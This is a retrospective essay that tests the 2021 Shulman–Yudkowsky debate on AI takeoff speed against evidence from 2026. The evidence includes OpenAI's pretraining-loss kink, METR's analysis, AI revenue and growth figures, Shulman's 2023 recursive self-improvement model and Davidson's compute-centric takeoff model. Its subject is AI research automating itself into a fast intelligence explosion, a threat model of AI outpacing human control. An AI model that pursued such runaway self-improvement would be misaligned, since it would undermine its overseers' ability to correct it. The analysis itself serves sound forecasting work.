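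Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals are among the most regulated tenth of industries, and that past growth occurred despite a normal rate of mistakes. He argued that if AI is powerful enough, its effect will be large even after the usual losses. He had lost an even-odds bet that the United States would control the pandemic under President Trump, but had correctly bet that the vaccines would be approved and deployed historically fast.

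They also disagreed about how far cheaper services would increase output. Yudkowsky pointed out that Amazon can't ship ten times as much just because its warehouse costs fall tenfold. Shulman replied that Amazon's sales had grown faster than its logistics costs had fallen, and that it still had much more market share to gain. Yudkowsky found machine translation a more plausible source of growth, because language keeps many people out of jobs they could otherwise do. But he had thought the same when GPT-2 came out in 2019, and no boom had followed.

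### How value can come before a sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky had trouble reconciling Shulman's forecast that AI would produce a great deal of economic value before it reached human level with his forecast that an intelligence explosion or the end of the world would then follow in less than a year. He thought Shulman must be expecting human-level AI to take a long time if AI was going to be "incredibly powerful tech" with time to enter the economy, but Shulman said he wasn't expecting that.

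The two forecasts are compatible because businesses can use an AI that still needs human help, while an intelligence explosion requires one that needs very little. Suppose AI does half the work in an insurance office and half the work in an AI laboratory, and people do the other half at their old speed. Each can get at most twice as much done. That would be very valuable to insurers and would help the laboratory too, but human researchers would still limit the pace of research. When AI can do the remaining half, this limit disappears, and each improvement can speed up the next. Insurers may therefore have years of growing profits before AI research suddenly accelerates.

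Shulman added that AI's economic impact should grow faster than its abilities, because early systems depend on people to install them, correct them and do the tasks they can't, while later ones can handle more of their own deployment. He also expected the wages of AI and hardware researchers to become extremely high as AI neared human level, so that much of its ability would go into making better AI. Before then, the weaknesses that kept AI from fully automating research would also hamper it in other industries. These qualifications leave less room for a long boom, since an AI reliable enough to run most of the economy would probably be close to running AI research too.

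Yudkowsky regarded Shulman's boom as one rather specific story among many, and thought his own view allowed more possibilities. Companies might have some strangely powerful products for a couple of years before the world ended. Or AI might reach roughly chimpanzee level, with little commercial value, and then improve very quickly once it could think in a fully general way.

### Smooth progress and the AlphaGo bet

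Shulman expected technical progress to be mostly continuous. The research group AI Impacts had searched historical data on technologies for sudden jumps, and the results strengthened his earlier impression that large ones were rare. Nuclear weapons were one of the most extreme cases, but the country that built them was the world's biggest spender, and much of the gain in destructive power per dollar came later, with the hydrogen bomb and the decade after it. In computing, he thought hardware improved quite steadily and software at a broadly similar rate, without leaps that brought ten years of progress in a single year. Progress looked smoother still on measures that mattered to large industries.

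A reader commenting on the transcript explained why this might be so. If a technology can improve in many ways, and many people are trying different ones, their gains add up to fairly smooth progress. A jump is more likely when one narrow path leads to a much better result than the others. Yudkowsky believed that general intelligence was such a case, and that smaller surprises were also common in the history of technology.

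Shulman had tested his approach by betting on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo won four games to one, which astonished many people who followed Go. Shulman expected a large gain because Go programs had been improving for years and DeepMind had greatly increased the money spent on them. He also extrapolated from the version that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui a few months earlier, and considered how DeepMind, which didn't want to lose in public, would decide when it was ready for a match. The bet therefore depended partly on his judgment of the company, but he predicted the apparent leap without assuming a mysterious breakthrough.

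The pace of AI progress has changed at least once since 2021. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of growth curve on four measures of ability, fitting each curve to earlier results and testing how well it predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when their attempts succeed. Scores jumped once when these models arrived, and the models then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones.

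The three measures mostly covered mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which uses machine-learning tasks that give a model only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the main change to April 2024, when the best score on its general index began rising 90 percent faster.

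The speed-up came at different times for different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, the forum writer nostalgebraist separated the scores by company. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's sped up similarly only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggested that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, a new method gave one company a temporary advantage, which is a little closer to Yudkowsky's picture than steady progress across the industry would be. But a doubling of pace is much smaller than ten years of gains in one year, and Anthropic caught up.

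### Whether GPT-4 would seem smarter

When GPT-3 came out in 2020, researchers already had scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's errors to its size and the amount of data and compute used to train it. GPT-3 performed about as the formulas predicted. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was evidence for Christiano's view and for that of Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI. But he compared betting on a trend to picking up pennies in front of a steamroller, because the bet wins a little each year the trend continues and loses more than all those gains in the year it stops.

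Yudkowsky then estimated what the trend implied for GPT-4. If somebody spent ten times the cost of GPT-3, or $120 million, two years later, and better algorithms made each operation four times as useful, the next model would have forty times as much effective compute. Shulman pointed to an OpenAI estimate that the compute needed for a given result halved every 16 months. That gives a factor of 2.8 over two years rather than four, and Yudkowsky lowered his total to thirty.

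Yudkowsky said he would not be terribly surprised if GPT-4 followed the graphs on benchmarks but did not seem much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. He gave the example of home computers, which became much faster between 1990 and 2000 but not between 2010 and 2020, although people could still draw a version of Moore's law that looked steady. He argued that graphs break down one day, and that what they mean in practice may break down earlier. Shulman replied that people's impressions of how sensible a model sounded had so far closely matched its benchmark scores, and that he expected this to continue.

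Shulman was right about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. According to OpenAI's technical report, it scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5, an improved version of GPT-3, scored around the bottom tenth. People preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's about 70 percent of the time. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3 itself would have been larger. This counts only slightly against Yudkowsky, who had said only that a disappointing GPT-4 would not surprise him. He thought the trend was much more likely to fail somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-6 than before GPT-4.

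Shulman did not expect the trends to continue forever either, and thought they were especially likely to change where researchers could see an obstacle coming. One such obstacle was that a model might eventually extract almost all the information in each character of its training text. Cotra added that past trends already include the effects of inventions such as the Transformer, so extending them assumes that researchers will keep making inventions of that size.

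### A test with two conditions

Yudkowsky asked Shulman what would convince him that they were living in Yudkowsky's world, the "Eliezerverse". Shulman answered that he would expect to see huge kinks in loss graphs on automated programming or on problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students. The kinks would have to come from a local discovery with much bigger effects than the Transformer, not from larger inputs.

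The condition matters because spending could also bend a curve. If a company suddenly trains a model with a hundred times as much compute, its loss may drop sharply, but anyone who knows the budget could have predicted most of the drop, and competitors with the same money could do the same. If one laboratory instead made a discovery worth a hundred times as much compute, outsiders would have no such warning, and the laboratory might get far ahead.

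Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's, though not certain. He doubted that a sharp drop in loss required anything much bigger than the Transformer. He expected kinks to become more likely as the end approached, and was not predicting them for the next three years in particular.

### OpenAI's loss data from 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported how well the company's models predicted a fixed set of text from its own code. OpenAI had kept this text out of the models' training. Pachocki wanted AI companies to use such measurements in common safety standards, and thought the need for them outweighed the risk of revealing OpenAI's progress to competitors.

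The measure is called log-perplexity, and is the same as pretraining loss. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the model sees the beginning of a passage and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For the token that actually comes next, one takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and then averages over the whole text:

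loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

If a model gives the right token a probability of one half every time, its loss is 0.69, and if it gives one quarter, the loss is 1.39. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but real models always stay above that because most text can't be predicted perfectly.

Two days later, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, analyzed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Cotra had taken part in the 2021 discussion. METR fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 and leaving out an unreleased internal model. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose by about 2 percent a year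 before the change and about 17 percent a year after it.

This is a kink in a loss graph for programming, as Shulman's first condition required. One year at the new rate produces about as much progress as seven years at the old one. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found that the speed-up could be from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines. The top of that range matches Shulman's example of a drastic jump, in which ten years of gains arrive in one year.

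The comparison looks so striking partly because OpenAI's earlier loss curve was so flat. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, did better, but steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

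Some of OpenAI's kink may also come from how the company measured loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Fewer, longer tokens are each harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, it could have hidden some progress and made the early line too flat. The tokenizer change would not explain the steep fall two years later. The set of test code was also small. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

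Shulman also mentioned Putnam problems in his test, but the published curve covers only code. Models have since solved research problems well beyond competition mathematics, but this doesn't show whether their loss on math problems fell smoothly or suddenly.

### What caused the fall

The second condition was that the kink come from a local discovery far bigger than the Transformer, rather than from larger inputs. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet check this properly, because the chart shows each model's release date but not its training compute. Raschka said he would love to see the same results plotted against compute.

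The best available explanation is a less dramatic one from the LessWrong user gw, who points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model finished around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI first solved its pretraining problems and applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated, then used the computing power it had acquired in the meantime for a few larger training runs. gw did not claim to know that this had happened, but thought METR should have included it as the default explanation.

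By a rough calculation, such a backlog could be large enough. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper that Shulman had cited to Yudkowsky, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell by about 3.4 percent with each doubling of compute. Nine months at the new rate would take OpenAI's loss from about 0.90 to 0.78, a fall of 13 percent, equivalent to four doublings of effective compute. At the rates Shulman gave for 2023, effective compute doubled about three and a half times a year, so nine months of ordinary growth would provide two or three doublings, and two years of postponed growth another seven.

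The estimate is crude because the 2020 figure comes from ordinary web text, and loss on code may respond differently, especially as it approaches the minimum set by the unpredictable part of the text. But the calculation makes it hard to treat the kink alone as proof of a discovery bigger than the Transformer. If gw is right, it is also fairer to compare the new rate with the average since 2022, including the flat years. The new rate is only three or four times that average.

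Other evidence suggests that methods improved, but not that one giant discovery was responsible. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. So Anthropic, at least, seems to have relied heavily on getting more out of each operation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, studied where such efficiency comes from by training small models with different combinations of each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods by a factor of 3.7.

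Better data usually comes from many separate improvements in collection and filtering, which fits Hanson's view of innovation better than Yudkowsky's. Data could matter for OpenAI's curve in particular, because if the company trained on more code, or on code more like its own, the loss on its own code would fall faster than the loss on other text. However, Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations, about a ten-millionth of the limit Faisal reports for most of Anthropic's models, and their data ended before the kink.

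AI may also have contributed, since by 2026 models were doing a growing share of AI research. Pachocki expects AI to contribute more. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, he thinks AI could help find a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027. That would be a much better test of Shulman's second condition, especially if OpenAI published its training compute along with the loss. At present the first condition is partly met, and nothing known about the cause meets the second.

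### How well loss tracks ability

Shulman's test relied on a sudden gain in ability appearing in loss graphs. OpenAI's data suggest that it might not. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and Faisal gives the figures.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
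| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict code almost equally well, but o1 and o3, which are reasoning models, score far higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than all three but is less capable than o3. Reinforcement learning happens after pretraining, so the pretraining loss curve doesn't measure what it adds. Someone watching only for kinks in that curve would have missed the 2024 speed-up, which appeared in mathematics and programming scores.

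In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss fell steeply, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a matching break. Three METR researchers suggested a possible reason in a note of 5 December. Apart from their loss, models differ in how well they use a long answer or chain of reasoning, and getting better at this can raise scores even when loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have gained more from this skill in some years and from better prediction in others, so that their overall scores rose steadily.

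Yudkowsky warned in 2021 that a trend can continue on a graph after it has stopped meaning what people thought it meant. He imagined benchmarks and other trend lines continuing while the models did not seem much smarter. He was right about the general danger, but the opposite of his example happened. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, loss almost stopped improving while the models became far more capable. Mowshowitz records that when OpenAI published its data, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the loss correctly every year without knowing what the models would be able to do.

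### Revenue, users and growth in 2026

The economic predictions are easier to compare with ordinary statistics. OpenAI had hardly any revenue in 2021. By the end of November 2026 its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, although it had barely grown in two months, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). As Shulman expected, the company's products have become a large business while still falling short of people in many kinds of work.

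In 2021 Yudkowsky offered, as a cheerful premise for a science fiction story, a near future in which billions of people use AI every day and it has generated trillions of dollars in value. The first part has nearly happened. OpenAI (September 2026) counted 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and PPC Land (October 2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's app had more than a billion a month. OpenAI's revenue equals less than 0.2% of the American economy. Revenue understates the benefit to people who use chatbots for free, but other developers' sales would have to be many times larger than OpenAI's to bring the total into the trillions.

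US growth has been strong but not extraordinary. Axios (November 2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed an upward revision of that growth rate partly to business investment in AI. At that pace, the economy would double in about 16 years. But building data centers raises output even if the AI in them never makes other industries more efficient. The automation Shulman described should eventually raise output per hour of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, found that this measure rose over the previous year at close to its average rate since the Second World War.

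So far, Yudkowsky's forecast of business as usual in GDP has held. This doesn't count strongly against Shulman, because he expected most of the economic impact to come late, accelerating as AI became able to manage its own deployment. Yudkowsky also underestimated how widely AI would be used commercially. He had suggested that AI chips might be used mainly at the fringes of the economy, for things like artificial girlfriends. Shulman called the example silly and expected large technology companies to build AI into their software and internal processes first, which is roughly what happened.

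His survey of industries has a mixed record. AI has spread quickly in software, which he had described as almost entirely unregulated. Waymo, whose driverless cars were still too expensive in 2021, now carries paying passengers in several American cities. Chatbots translate well enough for many everyday purposes, but the growth figures don't yet suggest the gain in labor mobility that would have impressed Yudkowsky. Most factories, restaurants and building sites still depend on human labor, and robots' limited abilities seem to explain this at least as well as regulation does.

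### Predictions too vague to score

Shulman never said how much value AI should create before it reaches human level, or by when. Yearly sales of $50 billion, yearly sales of $500 billion, or a tenth of world output could each count as "tons of economic value". He also gave no date for his claim about regulation and didn't say what share of each industry AI should have taken over, so slow adoption in any industry can be explained by saying that the technology isn't ready.

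Testing the prediction of an intelligence explosion within a year of broadly human-level AI requires deciding when AI has reached that level. Current models do some mathematics better than almost any person but still need human direction in much other work. Someone could call this human level and start counting the year now, unless they require an AI that can completely replace a researcher. The loss-curve test is more precise about causes than about size, since Shulman didn't say how steep a "huge" kink would have to be.

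Yudkowsky's forecasts are even harder to score. What he said fits both a world that gets powerful AI products before the end and one that doesn't, and "shortly before the world ends" can be dated only afterward. He tried to get a clearer dividing line from Shulman by asking what would alarm him if it started to happen without world output having risen above its trend three years earlier. Shulman replied that Yudkowsky might be confusing his views with Christiano's. An intelligence explosion that began tomorrow, after years of ordinary growth, would therefore count against Christiano more clearly than against Shulman.

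## The 2023 model of AI doing AI research

In his 2023 interview with Patel, Shulman explained the arithmetic behind his forecast of an intelligence explosion. He compared how fast a technology improves with how fast the research effort behind it has to grow, then asked what would happen if the technology itself supplied that effort. Yudkowsky had asked for this kind of curve in 2013, when he left the returns on reinvested thinking as an open problem.

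### The loop

In 2023 people still did nearly all the work that raises effective compute. Shulman counted low tens of thousands of them at the chip designer Nvidia, more than 70,000 at TSMC, and thousands or tens of thousands developing new AI methods. In his loop, AI takes over a growing part of this work:

1. AI systems do research tasks, so the field gets more research done each month.
2. The research produces better software and chips, which raise effective compute.
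3. Developers use the extra effective compute to run more copies of their AI and to train more capable ones.
4. The enlarged AI workforce goes back to the first step.

The third step has no counterpart in ordinary research. Better chips never gave the chip industry more engineers, so it had to find and train them. But if an AI can do an engineer's job, doubling the number of computers doubles the number of engineers. Shulman told Patel that counting copies gives only a lower bound on the benefit of more computers, because developers can also train larger models, and one large model usually achieves more than a small one called many times. He expected large models to work as researchers and managers and to hand the easy tasks to many models perhaps a hundredth of their size.

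The closest precedent Shulman could think of for AI doing AI research was the growth of humanity. Farming fed more people, and more people made more inventions. Hanson based his growth modes on the same history, but he fitted a series of steady exponentials to it rather than a single accelerating loop.

### When progress speeds up

As researchers use up the easy discoveries, each improvement takes more work than the last. A growing workforce speeds up progress only if it grows faster than the work needed for each improvement.

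Shulman first measured this for computer chips while he was at MIRI, mainly with data from Intel and other large manufacturers. In 2023 he cited a later paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Over the period it covers, operations per second per dollar rose a millionfold, while the research effort needed to keep up the pace rose 18-fold. These are about 20 and 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about 4.8 doublings of performance per dollar. Patel quoted yearly figures from the same paper, 35 percent growth in transistor density and 7 percent growth in researchers, which give a ratio of about 4.4.

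This ratio is the returns to research, r. If S is all the research effort spent so far and A is performance, both starting at 1, then A = Sʳ. (The chip data count effort per year, but when yearly effort grows at a steady rate, the running total soon grows at the same rate.)

While people do the research, S grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it, and that the number of AI researchers is proportional to A. With c as a constant, effort then accumulates at the rate

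dS/dt = cA = cSʳ

Dividing by S gives the proportional growth rate of S, cSʳ⁻¹. If r is above 1, this rate rises as effort accumulates, so progress accelerates. If r is 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the rate falls.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing the work. It therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long, so each doubling is shorter than the last when r exceeds 1.

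In his software example, Shulman started from a doubling time of eight months and guessed that each further doubling takes 25 to 35 percent more effort. With twice the workforce, the next doubling takes 5 months (8 × 1.25/2) at 25 percent or 5.4 months (8 × 1.35/2) at 35 percent. The corresponding values of r are 3.1 and 2.3. The table shows the results for other values of r, also starting with an eight-month doubling.

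| Returns to research, r | Extra effort for each new doubling | Length of second doubling | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 (chip data) | 16% | 4.6 months | 18 months |
| 3.1 | 25% | 5 months | 19 months |
| 2.3 | 35% | 5.4 months | 21 months |
| 1 | 100% | 8 months | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 169% | 10.8 months | 79 months |

Whether r is 2.3 or 4.8 hardly matters over five doublings. Whether it is above or below 1 matters a great deal.

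### What the example leaves out

The equation assumes that AI has already replaced every human researcher. If people still have to do some of the work, doubling the AI workforce less than doubles the amount of research done.

It also assumes that r stays the same when the workforce grows much faster than before. The historical figures include some wasted and duplicated work, but they come from fields whose workforces grew over years, and a field that doubles in months may waste more. Patel worried that a million copies of one mediocre researcher might add little, since a human field of a million people also contains hundreds of geniuses. Shulman answered that past fields, such as solar power, had kept responding to more effort, and that he saw no reason for returns to drop sharply just at the present level. He also pointed out, to people who think research mostly takes time, that AI can run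 ten or a hundred times faster than a person.

The value of r is less certain for software than for chips. Shulman relied on a study by Tamay Besiroglu and others that tracked papers, citations and employment. It suggested that the number of people advancing AI software doubled over several years, while the software doubled in less than a year. An r of 2.3 to 3.1 would mean the workforce doubled every 18 to 25 months.

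Finally, the equation has only one input, but real research also needs experiments, data and time to train each new model. When Shulman introduced the loop, he said that any other necessary input would eventually become a bottleneck.

### Why software comes first

The loop could include chip design as well as software. Nvidia designs chips and has TSMC make them, so AI could do Nvidia's design work on computers. Shulman thought AI equivalent to a million designers would soon find most of the gains possible with TSMC's existing production methods. But the first new chips would take months to arrive, while a better algorithm can make every existing chip more productive at once. Because software gives what Yudkowsky calls prompt returns and hardware gives delayed ones, Shulman expected AI to work mostly on software at first.

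The loop could therefore begin without any progress in hardware. Shulman thought that even if chip technology stopped improving, very long production runs might cut the cost of computing by about a factor of ten, after which the price of electricity would limit further savings.

### Why the loop starts below human level

Shulman looks for the point at which AI contributes about as much to research as people do, rather than the point at which it matches them at everything. A fax machine may raise office productivity by 0.1 percent, which is far too little to start a feedback loop even at the company that makes it. If AI raises the output of AI researchers by 50 or 100 percent, that is enough to matter. With a gain of 100 percent, the doubling time for software falls from eight months to four, and the next generation of AI may add 200 percent.

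An AI can reach that point despite serious weaknesses because it is cheap to run. Shulman told Patel that thousands of copies of a fairly dim system might do the work of one person. They could answer the same question many times and take a majority vote, or search through far more possibilities than a person would. They could also write training problems. OpenAI's staff will never write a billion programming exercises, but an AI could, along with automatic tests to check the answers. It could also choose exercises just hard enough for the next model to learn from.

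By contrast, AI that equals people in every respect would arrive well into the intelligence explosion. Existing factories could make tens of millions of advanced chips a year. Shulman imagined each chip running an AI as good as the best human experts, which would work around the clock and do the work of 40 or more ordinary researchers. The workforce would grow from tens of thousands to the equivalent of hundreds of millions. By the time AI is broadly human-level, he expected software to be doubling every four or even two months, and approaching a doubling every month. He therefore told Yudkowsky that such AI meant an intelligence explosion in less than a year.

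Patel objected that partial automation may achieve very little. A few exceptional people at OpenAI might be responsible for most of its progress, and a tool that writes routine code wouldn't replace them. Shulman saw a lot of truth in this, and compared partial automation to self-driving cars, which are almost useless if they crash ten times as often as people do. But he thought that much of AI research is engineering that AI can do for researchers, and that some tasks become more important when AI can do a billion times as many of them. He also conceded that the more progress is limited by work AI can't yet do, the more of the gains will come at the very end. Strong bottlenecks of this kind would therefore make takeoff later and more sudden, with less visible economic change beforehand, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expects.

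The loop slows again when researchers run out of software improvements that work on the available hardware. Shulman thought that AI would be "wildly super intelligent" at that stage even if algorithms couldn't get far beyond the brain's efficiency, because it would combine human abilities with more training, higher speed and the ability to copy itself. Further growth would depend on new chips, factories and robots.

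### Davidson's compute-centric model

Shulman's example begins when AI can already do all the research. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, modeled the years leading up to that point. Shulman told Patel that the project grew out of his own earlier work and that he advised on it, but that Davidson carried it forward. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch wrote the code and put the model online, where users can enter their own assumptions.

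*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) builds on Cotra's forecast, which compares the compute needed to train human-level AI with the compute that developers can afford. Cotra assumed that algorithms and hardware improve at fixed rates. In Davidson's model, both depend on research spending, which rises as AI becomes more valuable, and AI does part of the research before it can do everything.

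Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work, weighted by its economic value, and AI that could do all of it. He guessed that training the second AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. Takeoff would then last almost six years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, or two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. He thought growth would probably be faster than fivefold and could reach a hundredfold.

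The estimate of a 10,000-fold gap could be far too high or far too low. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and training a language model three times as large takes only about ten times as much compute. If chimpanzees couldn't do a fifth of our work and we can do all of it, the gap might be only tenfold. But AI is much better at some tasks than at others. People automated most of the work of 1700 without coming close to building machines that could do the rest, and AI might similarly do a fifth of today's work long before it can do all of it.

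Davidson also estimated how much AI would speed up its own development at the start of takeoff. If it could do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research, progress would be about 1.3 times as fast, and at 40 percent it would be 1.8 times as fast. These figures are slightly higher than the 1.25 and 1.67 that come from removing those tasks from people's workload. In his simulations, this help shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

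He gave these probabilities, on the condition that AI able to do all cognitive work arrives by 2100, and warned that they were not robust:

| Takeoff lasts less than | Whole economy | AI research only | Whole economy, if training needs are lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The middle column looks slower because it counts from an earlier point, when AI can do a fifth of AI research. Davidson expected that to happen before AI could do a fifth of all work. The last column assumes that the full AI needs about 10³¹ operations with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's own middle estimate was 10³⁶, and he thought such an AI was unlikely before 2030. Shulman's forecast for the ten years after 2023 was considerably more aggressive.

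Davidson expected superintelligence within a year of AI being able to do all cognitive work, unless people chose to go slower. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to skiing down Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still fast and terrifying. Such progress doesn't need a single discovery of the kind Yudkowsky looked for, but it is far too fast for the gradual adjustment Hanson expects.

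### Whether researchers can replace experiments

An AI researcher with a promising idea usually has to train a model to find out whether it works, so a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computers. In 2023 Shulman told Patel that DeepMind had until recently spent more on salaries than on compute for experiments, but that spending had been shifting strongly toward compute. Extra free labor helps less as compute's share of spending grows.

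Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough extra researchers can always make up for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, adding researchers raises output only up to a ceiling, because they run out of useful things to do with the computers they have.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a common formula for the second case. With compute K, labor L and equal weights on both, one version is

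R = (½K^(−0.2) + ½L^(−0.2))^(−5)

where R is research output and the elasticity is about 0.83. If K stays at 1, output can never exceed 2⁵ = 32, so even an unlimited supply of godlike AI researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. Doubling the output takes about 4.5 times as many researchers. Multiplying their number by 10,000, roughly the jump Shulman described, raises output only fifteenfold.

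Even a fifteenfold speedup would cut an eight-month doubling to about 16 days. Later doublings would take longer, because each one takes more effort and the workforce could no longer keep up. But if each took 25 percent more effort than the last, the first five together would take little more than four months. A bottleneck of this strength would prevent endless acceleration but still allow a very large jump. A much stronger one could prevent both, but Epoch AI, which raised the objection, wrote that it knew of no good estimate of the bottleneck's strength.

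Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily compute can substitute for researchers from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted strongly toward compute. They appear to have done so, and the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58. If that estimate is right, Shulman's condition holds unchanged, and an explosion depends on whether r is above 1.

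But realistic experiments need more compute as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the largest current models. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically distinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a fixed team of people, which Whitfill and Wu thought fairly implausible.

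The second estimate is weak evidence for a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warned that the result could be badly wrong because of it. The one-third figure is also doubtful, since Epoch AI later estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute on experiments and only 10 percent on final training runs. Both estimates are also based on just 27 observations.

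The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about which experiments are useful. Suppose a company can afford ten full-size training runs a year, and a better algorithm halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The company can now run twenty experiments a year at the old level. Forethought relies on savings like this to argue that better software could keep speeding up experiments and training runs. But if the company uses the new algorithm to train stronger models with the same compute, and only experiments at the new level are informative, it can still run only ten useful experiments a year.

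Shulman told Patel that very large experiments would be expensive, and that AI would have to learn more from small networks and small problems in mathematics and programming. This works only if lessons from small models carry over to large ones, and research by Gundlach and others suggests that they may not always do so. Pretraining methods improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, they found, but only 1.5 at small scale. Some good algorithms may therefore be of little use without more compute. But researchers may have found such algorithms because companies kept buying more chips, and might have found others if the chips had run out.

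Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that both sides rely on shakier data than most people realize. A laboratory could settle part of the question by randomly assigning some teams more researchers and others more compute, then comparing their progress. No laboratory has published such a trial.

### Estimates from 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoided having to know exactly how people, AI and compute combine. They asked instead how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. In their model, progress accelerates without extra compute or staff if the product of these three quantities exceeds 1:

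- the returns to research, which is Shulman's r
- the response of research effort to more capable AI
- the response of AI's capability to better algorithms

For the first, they estimated that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples, so r is about 1, much lower than Shulman's 2.3 to 3.1. The difference comes from the estimates of effort, since Shulman's eight-month doubling time is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency a year, nearly the same as theirs. His figures imply a workforce that grows by 40 to 60 percent a year, whereas the leading companies have been doubling or tripling their staff and have roughly tripled their compute for experiments. An r of 1 may be too low, because companies also use ideas from universities and competitors, and that wider community grows more slowly than their own staff.

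Estimates of software progress also vary widely. Another estimate cited in the paper, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is a tenfold gain a year, including gains from everything done after pretraining. If effort triples over the same period, r is about 2.1, close to Shulman's range.

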